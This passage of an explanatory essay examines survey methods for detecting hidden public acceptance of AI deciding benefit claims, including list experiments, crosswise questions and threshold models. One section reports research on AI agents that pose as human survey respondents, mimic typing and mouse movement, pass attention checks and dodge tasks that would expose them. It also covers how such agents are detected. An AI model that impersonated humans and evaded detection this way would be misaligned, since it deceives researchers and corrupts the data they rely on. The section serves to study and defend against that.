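The 17-point gap for the telemarketer is easy to understand, because a person can dislike sales calls without wanting to forbid a machine from making them. For the teacher, slightly more people would use one than thought it should exist, although with only 100 respondents this difference could be due to chance. The same was true of an AI that determines who is eligible for government programmes, the closest item to benefit claims. One participant would have accepted it if it only read and screened the forms and left the decisions to others. Asking people whether they would use an AI, or whether it should exist, is a poor substitute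 for asking who should decide.

People may also support uses of AI that they don't fully trust. *The "trust paradox" of AI* (Dolan, 2023) describes a survey of 1,008 Americans by Sarah Kreps and three colleagues in October 2022. Respondents supported several uses of AI more than they trusted them, and the difference was largest for police surveillance, followed by armed drones and self-driving cars. Supporters believed that the benefits outweighed the risks, hoped that later versions would be more trustworthy, or feared missing out. Low trust in a poll therefore doesn't necessarily mean opposition, though the gap isn't evidence that respondents were hiding their views, since they professed both the support and the distrust. Respondents also preferred systems in which both humans and machines can make decisions to systems fully controlled by either.

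Many people use AI for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. The most obvious is convenience, which may explain part of the 80% in the hiring experiment, because the AI let applicants book interviews sooner. Staff may also have to use a tool they don't want because their employer requires it. Others may choose AI because they expect the alternative to be worse. Brian Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that many applicants, especially women, felt less judged and less anxious with the AI. In a separate hiring experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that more women completed their applications when an AI would assess them, apparently because they expected human assessors to be biased. A woman who picks the AI for this reason might still prefer a fair human assessor to the AI.

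Applicants may also choose strategically. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the same hiring experiment, in which people pick the interviewer that will make them look stronger. Employers can then treat the choice as a clue to the applicant's ability. If applicants know this, they have to consider what employers will infer if they choose the AI, and their choice reveals even less about which interviewer they like.

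People can also use AI while sincerely wanting a rule against it. Suppose two applicants compete for one job, and each would sooner write their own cover letter. Doing so is worth as much to them as a 10-point better chance of the job. If only one uses AI, that person's chance rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance. Their scores, adding 10 points for writing their own letter, are:

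| | The other writes their own | The other uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| I write my own | 60 | 40 |
| I use AI | 70 | 50 |

Each applicant does better by using AI whatever the other does, so both use it and score 50. Both would score 60 if a rule stopped them from using it. A log would show that both use AI and a poll would show that both support a ban, though neither is lying or confused. The same can happen with decision authority. Claimants might all choose a faster AI decision for themselves but vote to keep caseworkers for everyone, if they fear that the agency will dismiss its caseworkers once too few people ask for one.

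Researchers can separate these motives by asking survey respondents what they would choose for themselves today, what they would choose if both options were equally fast and cheap, and what rule they would want for everyone. Only the last question measures approval of AI authority as a public arrangement. The difference between answers to the first two shows how much of the use depends on convenience.

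### An algorithm as the boss

Even if use and approval differ, people might come to approve of AI as they get used to using it. In Mun and colleagues' survey, people who used generative AI more often were more willing to see the applications developed. But people who already like AI probably use it more, so this pattern can't show whether use or approval came first.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment that randomly gave people an algorithm as a boss. In February 2023, the researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk and asked whether they would support using predictive algorithms instead of humans for public decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. They also offered the workers a $1 job cataloguing texts and a $3 job rating comments, and wrote the descriptions so that people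 would want the $3 job.

Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got. Half were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest that a named member of staff had. In reality, the researchers had assigned everyone at random, and both jobs involved the same work. Four to seven days after that, 1,502 workers answered the policy questions again, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

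Having an algorithmic boss did not change workers' support for AI in public policy. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale, and none was statistically significant. Being turned down for the better job by an algorithm made no difference either, even though some workers complained bitterly about it, including one who wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally".

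Two checks help in interpreting this experiment's finding of no effect. First, workers noticed who was in charge. In the algorithm group, 73% correctly remembered that an algorithm had assigned their job, and workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. Second, workers' policy views could change. Workers rated comments about either AI or fashion, and those who read mostly positive comments about AI moved about 0.044 points towards supporting it, an effect that lasted for days. The 95% interval around the largest estimate for the algorithmic boss ends at about 0.025, so working under one could have shifted views by at most a little over half as much as those comments did.

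This makes it risky to assume that approval of AI authority will rise as more people work with AI. But the experiment also compares different tasks, and an algorithm that hands out a $3 job has little in common with one that grants parole. The researchers suggest that such an experience might affect views on AI in government hiring but not other policy views. Participants also had only a single brief encounter with the algorithm, at a time when only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT. Working under an AI supervisor for years, or receiving a benefit decision from the kind of system the survey asks about, could have a different effect.

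## Combining the measures and ruling out false gaps

List experiments, crosswise questions, paid guesses and delegation experiments can each show a gap between professed and private attitudes when nobody is hiding anything. Because they go wrong for different reasons, a researcher can rule out many false gaps by running them all on one sample, along with a few items with known answers.

### One survey for all the measures

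A hypothetical survey asks 4,500 adults about one proposal to have an AI system decide routine disability claims, with appeals going to a human official. Software assigns each person at random to one of four groups.

| Group | People | How they give their own view | What they answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,000 | "Yes", "no" or "not sure" | A paid guess of how many in this group said yes |
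| List | 1,500 | Counts on two lists of five statements | An unpaid guess of how many would privately accept, then the direct question |
| Crosswise | 1,000 | A crosswise question on the proposal and an anchor question, in random order | Nothing more about AI |
| Choice | 1,000 | A binding choice between an AI and a human decision | Nothing more about AI |

People in the choice group apply for a $10 payment under written rules and choose whether an AI system or a human official decides their application. They can appeal to a human either way, and either decision takes a day, so speed can't explain the choice. Half read that nobody will see their choice, while the other half read that 20 other participants will see it along with their first name.

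Using separate groups is the main protection against contamination, because a list can change the direct answers that follow it. This survey extends a popular three-way split, described by Aronow and colleagues, in which people get the short list, the long list or only the direct question. The list group also answers the direct question at the end, but the researcher uses those answers only to check that people who openly accept the proposal also include it in their list count.

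People give their own view before they guess other people's, since a question about others may remind them that others could judge them. Questions about their own AI use come last. The invitation shouldn't mention AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited people with a notice titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", and the researchers suspect that it attracted those who already knew and liked the technology. Recruitment for all four groups should open at the same time and offer the same expected bonus, or the groups may attract different kinds of people.

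### Items with known answers

The two lists have different control items. In each, four statements stay the same and the fifth is one of these:

- the AI proposal;
- an everyday statement, "Benefit offices should close on Wednesday afternoons";
- a statement that nobody should accept, "Disability benefit should go only to people without disabilities".

Each person sees a different kind of fifth statement in each list, so nobody sees the AI proposal twice. The estimate of private support is the average count with the AI proposal minus the average count with the unacceptable statement. Averaging this estimate over both lists gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if counts have a standard deviation of 1.

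Both counts come from five-item lists, so random answers cancel out when the counts are compared. Using lists of equal length also avoids the higher counts that a longer list can produce by itself. *Placebo Statements in List Experiments* (Ostwald and Riambau, 2019) reports clear evidence of this effect in a face-to-face survey in Singapore, though only among people with little education.

The Wednesday statement tests whether the list format itself creates a gap. People have little reason to hide a view on office hours, so the list and the direct question should show about the same support. The researcher should use a pilot to find an everyday statement about as popular as the AI proposal, because some errors depend on a statement's popularity. If support for Wednesday closing is 12 points higher with the list than with the direct question, a 12-point gap for the AI proposal is not evidence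 of hidden support.

At this sample size, the two lists would have to differ by about 25 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing them is therefore a weak check, and a failure is more informative than a pass.

### Methods that fail their own tests

The two estimates from a double list experiment often disagree. In *Sex, Lies and Measurement*, Chuang, Dupas and colleagues (2021) tested indirect methods in two studies of sexual and reproductive health. In Côte d'Ivoire, they used a double list experiment for each of 12 sensitive questions. According to economist Berk Özler's World Bank blog post about the paper, also titled *Sex, Lies, and Measurement*, the two estimates differed significantly for five of the 12 questions among women and four among men. Even at a lenient 10% significance level, chance would produce only about one significant difference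 in 12.

Chuang and colleagues tested randomized response in Cameroon on four statements about sexual behaviour. Each instruction had a one-half chance, as with a spinner set at 0.5, so half of the respondents should have said yes whatever the truth was. The highest share saying yes was 36%, or 38% when people operated the device themselves. If the shortfall came from people who always said no, they made up at least 28% of respondents when others operated the device. With a spinner set at 0.75, the same share of people always saying no would turn true support of 25% into an estimate of 4%.

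Some people erred the other way. Among those who had directly admitted to having sex without a condom, 58% said yes under randomized response, significantly more than half. The list data and the randomized response data came from different countries, so the tests can show whether each method is internally consistent but not whether the two methods give the same results.

In the invented survey, 200 people in the crosswise group could get the AI proposal paired with "My mother's birthday falls in the first half of the year". About half of them should choose "both or neither". This fifty-fifty test detects people who favour one answer, but it misses random answering, which would also split people about evenly between the two options. The test is therefore not sufficient for knowing whether the method worked, although Özler calls it necessary and sufficient. The anchor question is still necessary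 to detect people who aren't reading.

### When two methods agree and may both be wrong

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used much of this design in July 2026. They asked 2,500 people on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there, which is a question about AI use rather than approval of AI authority. Of these people, 504 chosen at random answered directly, and the other 1,996 completed a double list experiment after getting a practice count right. The researchers also varied which list came first and which list contained the sensitive statement.

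When asked directly, 11.3% of respondents admitted to using AI. The list estimate was 14.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. Blair and Imai's test detected no design effect in either list. An analyst with only these results could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone was hiding their AI use.

But the researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to records of 712,930 study submissions. They found that 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. In a follow-up survey, 63% of the general sample said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had also used it on a study, they alone would make up about 43% of the sample, three times the list estimate.

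The 43% figure is rough and may be too high. The 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use AI. An AI classifier decided which chats had helped with a study, and a single mistake could count a worker who had never used AI as one who had. Respondents may also have forgotten using AI, or left out studies that allowed it. Still, the true figure would have to be less than half of 43% to fall within the list's interval. Agreement between a direct question and a list is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

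Markhof reaches a similar conclusion in a World Bank presentation. Four survey methods gave very different estimates but were about equally accurate, and standard checks, including those of Chuang and colleagues, didn't reliably catch unintentional errors. Respondents made more of these errors as the burden on them increased, which is a reason to give each person in the invented survey only one or two unusual tasks.

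### Answers that no person wrote

There is growing worry that some survey respondents aren't people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent Westwood built to complete surveys on its own. It keeps a consistent age, education and party, moves the mouse like a person and makes typing errors. Using o4-mini, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, and it declined 98% of tasks that would have exposed it as a machine, such as reciting the Constitution.

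Completing a survey costs the agent about 5 cents and might pay $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

This shows what agents can do but doesn't measure how many there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a managed panel. They also treat a person asking a chatbot for help as a separate case. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer.

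Estimates of how common AI agents are in online surveys conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform, and most of the flagged answers looked like they came from scripted bots rather than AI agents. In a trial, the detection tool had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. But as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check its tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared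 with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed were probably careless humans, who may be more common online than in a laboratory.

Respondents who get help from chatbots seem rare on well-run panels too. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific of using AI, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are higher partly because they count anyone who used AI for at least one written answer.

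#### How machine answers would shift each measure

An agent asked directly would probably give the respectable answer. Chapala (2025) confirmed in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* that simulated respondents favor socially desirable answers on sensitive topics, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found this tendency particularly strong in models trained to follow instructions. If the respectable view is that humans should decide, agents' answers to direct questions would understate their support for AI decision authority.

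The same agent might still count the AI proposal on a list. When Chupilkin asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly, it never approved of torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike. But its average count rose when any of these was on a list. Suppose 20% of humans accept AI deciding claims, and 10% of the sample are agents that always say no directly but add an average of 0.6 to their count when the proposal is on the list. The direct figure would be 18% and the list figure 24%. This six-point gap would look just like hidden human support, and the unacceptable statement wouldn't expose the agents, since they can correctly reject it.

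A crosswise question could be distorted more, because an agent has no mother and must invent her birthday. An agent that rejects the proposal and always places the birthday outside the last three months of the year would always choose "both or neither", whereas the formula is based on only three-quarters of those who reject the proposal doing so. Each such agent counts as minus half a supporter, so if they made up 10% of the sample and 20% of the humans supported the proposal, the estimate would be 13%. If the agents always chose "exactly one" instead, each would count as one and a half supporters, and the estimate would be 33%. Agents that always choose "both or neither" would also raise the share choosing it on the anchor question, which could hide careless answers by humans. These are predictions from the formula, and real agents may invent more varied birthdays.

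An AI agent's guesses about others' views could resemble pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested this with groups of AI agents, 80% of which were instructed to oppose a policy privately. After a group discussion, dissenting agents estimated private opposition at 42% to 66% on average, depending on the model. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models can also predict what people believe about others' climate views. An agent imitating a typical citizen may therefore reproduce that citizen's mistakes about what others believe.

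Paying for accuracy also gives people a reason to ask a chatbot, and Sehgal and colleagues found more use of AI help in better-paid studies. Asking about "other people in this survey" helps, since a chatbot can't look up the answer. In the choice group, AI agents that chose the same way whether or not they had an audience would make the difference between private and visible choices look smaller than it is among people.

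#### Which safeguards survive

Attention checks and impossible claims no longer catch a capable AI agent. Software that detects AI-written text can't check an answer that is only a count or a yes. Even for written answers, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a particular respondent. The paper's own method looks for patterns across several written answers, such as suspiciously even lengths. It caught 28% of agents when set to wrongly flag 5% of humans. If 1% of the 4,500 respondents were agents, it would flag about 13 agents and 223 humans.

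Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can show when someone pastes in a chatbot's answer. But Westwood's agent types one key at a time, and someone who asks a chatbot for a count only has to type one digit. Recording keystrokes or checking identity documents also makes a promise of anonymity harder to believe, which could create the concealment the survey is meant to measure. Asking people not to use AI is at least harmless. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 respondents of using it, though a sample that small could produce this result by chance.

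Controlling who can enter the survey is the safeguard most likely to last. Westwood recommends inviting people at randomly chosen home addresses, because it isn't practical to set up an AI agent for a single survey that nobody can volunteer for. Invited people could still consult a chatbot. Interviewing them in person would mostly prevent this, but they would have to answer in front of an interviewer, which is the situation list experiments and randomized response were designed for.

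If 1% of a panel's respondents are agents, they could widen the gap between list and direct answers by at most about one point, even if every agent rejected the proposal when asked directly and counted it on the list. If 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk behaved this way, they could create an apparent gap of 11 to 16 points.

### Panels full of AI users

Human respondents on online panels may be unusual as well. Sehgal and colleagues' figure of 63% using ChatGPT weekly comes from people who do online tasks for money. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* cites earlier evidence that Prolific's participants know more about technology than the public does. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI. Of these, 14 claimed representative samples, but they used the term inconsistently.

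Suppose 26% of weekly ChatGPT users accept the proposal and 10% of other people do. A panel with 63% weekly users would show 20% support. If only 40% of the country uses ChatGPT weekly, national support would be about 16%. Weighting the sample by AI use can correct this if a good national survey supplies the target. Because the samples can differ in this way, a researcher should never subtract a national poll's direct figure from an online panel's list estimate.

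### Reading one set of results

Suppose the survey finds 20% support from direct answers and 32% from the lists, with a margin of 9 points. The paid and unpaid guesses both average 12%. In the choice group, 45% choose the AI in private and 30% do when others can see. The crosswise group fails its anchor question, so the researcher excludes its results.

The list estimate is 12 points above the direct one, with an interval from about 3 to 21 points. This supports some hidden acceptance, but the interval is too wide to show how much. If the Wednesday closing item shows no gap, the list format is a less likely explanation. Indecision is harder to rule out. If 15% of the direct group answered "not sure" and half of such people include the proposal in their list count, indecision accounts for 7.5 of the 12 points, and the other 4.5 could be chance.

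The guess of 12% is 8 points below the direct figure, so respondents underestimate how many others openly accept the proposal. Both figures concern professed answers, so the gap between them is not evidence of concealment. Respondents may also have pictured the whole country instead of a panel full of AI users, in which case their guess was more accurate than it seems.

The unpaid guess is 20 points below the list estimate, and it is still 11 points too low if private support is only 23%, the bottom of the interval. This gap supports pluralistic ignorance, as long as the list experiment works and people noticed that the question was about private views.

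The comparison between private and visible choices gives the clearest result. Participants were randomly assigned to choose with or without an audience, and the two groups differed by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6. People evidently expect others to disapprove of letting an AI decide. As in other public-versus-private tests, the difference is probably larger than the bias in an ordinary poll.

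The 20% public figure and the 45% private figure do not measure support for the same thing. The 45% privately chose the AI for their own $10 application, while the survey question proposed a rule for people who depend on the money. That difference could account for all 13 points between the private choices and the list estimate of 32%. The list estimate is close to the 30% who chose the AI visibly, but this is a coincidence, since the list measures private opinion about a policy and the 30% made a public choice about themselves.

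The researcher should write down how to read each pattern before collecting the data:

| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| List above direct, no gap for the everyday item | Some people hide acceptance | "Not sure" answers, AI agents |
| List above direct, similar gap for the everyday item | The list format raises the estimate | The raw counts |
| List below direct | Some people feign acceptance | People leaving items out of their counts |
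| List and direct agree, guesses much lower | Pluralistic ignorance without falsification | Whether both methods miss the same people |
| Private choice above visible choice | People expect disapproval of choosing AI | Whether visibility also changes a harmless choice |
| Private choice above list | People want AI for themselves but not as a rule | Differences in stakes or convenience |
| The two lists disagree | The control items affect the answers | A new pilot, before drawing any conclusion |

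## Whether repeated surveys could warn of an abrupt shift

Suppose 60 of the 100 adults in Ruth's town privately accept AI deciding routine benefit claims, subject to appeal, but only 30 say so. Open support could double without anyone changing their mind. A yearly list experiment would show the council this hidden support before ordinary polls did, but the number of people who privately accept a proposal is a poor guide to when they will start to say so.

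### One threshold in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others they must see rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

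The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, a change no survey could detect. Yet Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The same arithmetic applies to residents deciding whether to say at a council meeting that AI should decide claims. All 100 might privately accept the proposal in both versions of the town, so a perfect measure of private attitudes would give 100% in both. Yet everyone ends up speaking in one version and only one person in the other.

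To calculate the outcome for any group, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* have spoken so far, the share speaking in the next round is

next *r* = *F*(*r*)

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only how widely they spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

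A group whose members are more willing to act on average can act less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning that each person will join once one other person has. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody acts, whereas everyone joins in the group with thresholds from 0 to 99.

They also tested groups in which people sometimes act too early or hold back too long. In simulated groups of 100, with a bell curve of thresholds at its tipping point, about a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone if people followed their thresholds exactly. With an average error rate of 3%, the cascades reached everyone within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took only 10 rounds, but groups of 10 remained unpredictable. Someone acting early by mistake could also start a cascade in a group where nobody's threshold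 was low enough to go first. A country may therefore be easier to forecast than a small office, but only for someone who already knows its thresholds.

### Why people wait, and what they can see

Thresholds differ because people have different reasons to keep quiet. When Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applies the trade-off between reputation and sincerity (*E*) to revolutions, each side rewards its supporters more as it grows. In a simplified version, openly supporting AI decisions earns a reputational reward equal to *S*, the share who already support them openly, and opposing them earns 1 − *S*. Someone who privately accepts the proposal speaks up when

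*S* + *E* > 1 − *S*, which means *S* > (1 − *E*)/2

If Ruth's *E* is 0.4, her threshold is 30%. A neighbour whose *E* is above 1 would speak up even if nobody else did. *E* is negative for a resident who privately rejects the proposal, because supporting it would be insincere. If that resident's *E* is −0.4, they will claim to accept AI decisions once open support passes 70%.

Polls may therefore be wrong in the opposite direction after a shift, counting people who only pretend to agree, whereas before it they miss people like Ruth. Kuran describes something similar in Iran in 1978–79, when many of the Shah's supporters joined Ayatollah Khomeini's camp as the Shah's defeat became more likely. Those who most strongly preferred the Shah held out longest.

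People also respond to the share they can see, which may be very different from the true share. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and someone with a threshold of 50% has not. That person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The rioters therefore count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. If supporters of AI decisions talk only in a closed online group, other residents may see almost no support, even if the group is large.

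The first speaker's influence also depends on how much weight others give to a lone example. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, simulated groups of 20 in which everyone starts out silent. A person who copies others and has seen one person speak will follow with probability (1/20) raised to the power 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is that weight. This is 74% if *γ* is 0.9 and 22% if *γ* is 0.5. But if people copy others more than about 80% of the time, hardly anyone speaks first and silence prevails.

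Even towns with identical survey results can behave differently. Granovetter considered a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In 37% of the crowds, nobody would start a riot. In another 14%, one person would start but nobody would follow, because nobody had a threshold of 1%. About half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city.

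Average private support shows how much open opinion could change, but the timing depends on how thresholds are distributed and on what people can see.

### What it costs to track private opinion

Measuring only the potential for change is already expensive, because comparing two surveys combines the random errors of both. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d*, each wave needs about

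*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *v* / *d*²

people, where *v* is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of respondents. For a standard list experiment with a standard deviation of 1, *v* is 4. For a direct question at 25% support, it is 0.1875. The table gives the number of people needed in each wave.

| Method | To detect a 5-point change | To detect a 10-point change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 25,000 | 6,300 |
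| Double list | 12,500 | 3,100 |
| Crosswise question (*p* = 0.25) | 5,900 | 1,500 |
| Direct question | 1,200 | 300 |
| Average guess about others | 400 | 100 |

The last row assumes that guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points. The crosswise figures assume that everyone answers attentively, and correcting for carelessness would raise those figures considerably.

Few surveys of opinion about AI are large enough to detect changes with a list experiment. In Baumann and colleagues' Swiss surveys, the share of respondents who wanted a human alone to decide rose by 7.5 percentage points in about a year and a half. A standard list experiment would have needed about 11,000 people in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

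With 2,000 people per survey, a standard list would reliably detect a change between two surveys only if it were at least about 18 points. Adding more surveys helps only a little. If private support rose steadily over five yearly surveys of that size, the total rise would still have to be about 16 points to be reliably detected.

Questioning the same people each time is cheaper because it takes fewer respondents. If the correlation between people's counts in the two waves is 0.6, the number needed to detect a 5-point change falls from 25,000 to about 10,000. Each person must stay in the same group, because someone who saw the short list one year and the long list the next could reveal their view through the change in their count. Researchers also have to limit dropout, since the people who leave may be those who most want to hide their views.

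### Surprises explained afterwards

Kuran collected evidence that well-informed people had predicted three revolutions poorly. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Khomeini privately expected the Shah to survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion, which began within weeks. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support.

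After each revolution, writers found plenty of causes. Kuran argues that preference falsification explains why revolutions surprise people and later seem inevitable. When people hide their opposition, a government looks secure. Once they speak out, their grievances become visible and provide evidence for almost any theory of why the revolution happened.

This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a successful forecast. The three cases are famous because the governments fell. They leave out governments that survived with just as much hidden opposition, so they can't show how often a large gap between private and public opinion leads to a sudden change, which is what someone who found such a gap in views on AI authority would need to know.

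Surveys taken after the event have a related weakness. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern used a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents to study the protests that had helped bring down the East German government. They concluded that political discontent, more than economic discontent, had been a major reason for taking part. In a reply to Susanne Lohmann, Opp used surveys from the same year to argue that protesters had overestimated their chance of success.

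If respondents had been as confident as they recalled, mistaken optimism may have moved people as much as any discovery of others' true views. A survey that only compared private and public opinion would have missed that optimism. But respondents in 1990 already knew that the protests had succeeded, and they may have remembered more confidence than they had felt.

Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier that came closer to a forecast. Dozier had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's characteristics were related to their thresholds, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from standard methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far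 better, and many were close to 100% accurate.

However, all the adoptions had already happened. Granovetter warns that nobody could have measured some of the characteristics before the period began, so part of the accuracy may come from information that a real forecaster wouldn't have had. Explaining half of the variation in thresholds is also a demanding standard for a survey about AI, where no one has yet observed people's thresholds.

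### A forecast that worked in the laboratory

The best evidence that a threshold model can predict change comes from an experiment. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the software paired people at random and each chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Individual payoffs then switched at random, round by round, until everyone would earn more from green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger for the one whose colour fewer people had chosen, so early movers paid the most.

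Everyone knew how preferences were changing, so mistaken beliefs about what others wanted couldn't hold a group back. The question was whether people would act on preferences they knew others shared. If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *m* is the maximum penalty, the share that must switch before the rest have reason to follow is

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*m*

The tipping threshold is 43% when *b* is 14% of *m*, and 30% when *b* is 40% of *m*. Some people will move earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. Someone who expects to bring it forward by *γ* rounds has a personal threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*m*, and will go first if this is zero or less. Given Andreoni and colleagues' estimates of *γ*, about 1% of those who preferred green would go first at a tipping threshold of 43%, and 55% would at a threshold of 30%. The model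 therefore predicts that successful change drops sharply at a tipping threshold of around 35%.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
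| Baseline with faster feedback on behaviour | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Its parameters came partly from the same data, but it also predicted behaviour accurately when the researchers estimated the parameters from half of the conditions and applied them to the rest. However, it predicted only whether a group changed by the end, not in which round. The researchers also chose the benefits and penalties themselves, whereas nobody knows what a resident would gain or lose by speaking up for AI decisions.

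A widening gap between private preference and behaviour may not lead to a shift. Nearly everyone in the baseline groups came to prefer green, but according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, an account by the same researchers, the share who chose it never exceeded 20%. A perfect survey, repeated every round, would have shown the gap growing towards 80 points, yet no shift followed.

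People who want change may help to prevent it. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, and some who raised it already preferred green. They apparently wanted to avoid the losses that come while a group is divided. Residents who privately accept AI decisions could likewise criticise the first neighbour to say so, to avoid a bitter argument in the town.

### A rising gap as a warning sign

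Drawing on a new model, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) write in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* that opinion is about to flip if the gap between people's attitudes and their beliefs about others' attitudes grows while silence doesn't.

In their model, each person has a private attitude *y*, from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new one), and a belief *z* about the average attitude of others on the same scale. They can speak for the new norm (*x* = 1), speak for the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and they choose whichever gives the highest value of

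*bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*zx*

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, *c* is the cost of speaking, *k*₁ is how much the person cares about being sincere, and *k*₂ is how much they care about fitting in. Suppose *b* and *c* are both 0.2, *k*₁ is 0.4 and *k*₂ is 0.6. If Ruth mildly favours AI decisions (*y* = 0.5) but thinks the town is against them (*z* = −0.6), speaking for them scores −0.16, speaking against them scores −0.24, and silence scores zero, so she stays silent. If *z* rises to −0.3, speaking for them scores 0.02 and she speaks.

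Attitudes in the town then change faster than residents' beliefs about them, because a few people changing their minds hardly affects what the average resident sees. The gap grows, then closes as more people visibly switch. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore be a temporary result of real attitude change, even if everyone speaks honestly.

The warning sign follows from the simulations, but Gavrilets and colleagues present no data that test it. They show that the model is consistent with existing surveys on climate action, women's rights and abortion, but it explains these results after the fact, and a different model might explain them equally well.

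Even if the model is right, it doesn't show how soon an abrupt shift would happen. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 steps in the model could represent 50 to 100 days for a frequent choice such as recycling, or 10 to 40 years for exposure to debate about abortion. Most people rarely think about who decides benefit claims, so the longer timescale may be closer. A single survey can't show whether a 10-point gap is growing or shrinking.

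Theories also differ on which gap to watch. In these simulations, the share of speakers who misrepresent their view falls steadily, so the gap between list and direct answers could shrink as a shift approaches. Meanwhile, the gap between perceived and actual views widens before it narrows. In Kuran's account, however, preference falsification can remain widespread until the moment people speak out. A researcher who tracked only one gap could miss the shift that the other theory predicts.

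### Three indicators for AI authority

A tracking survey could repeat the question about letting AI decide routine disability claims, with appeals going to a human, and record three things each time. No one appears to have tested whether any of them can forecast opinion about AI authority.

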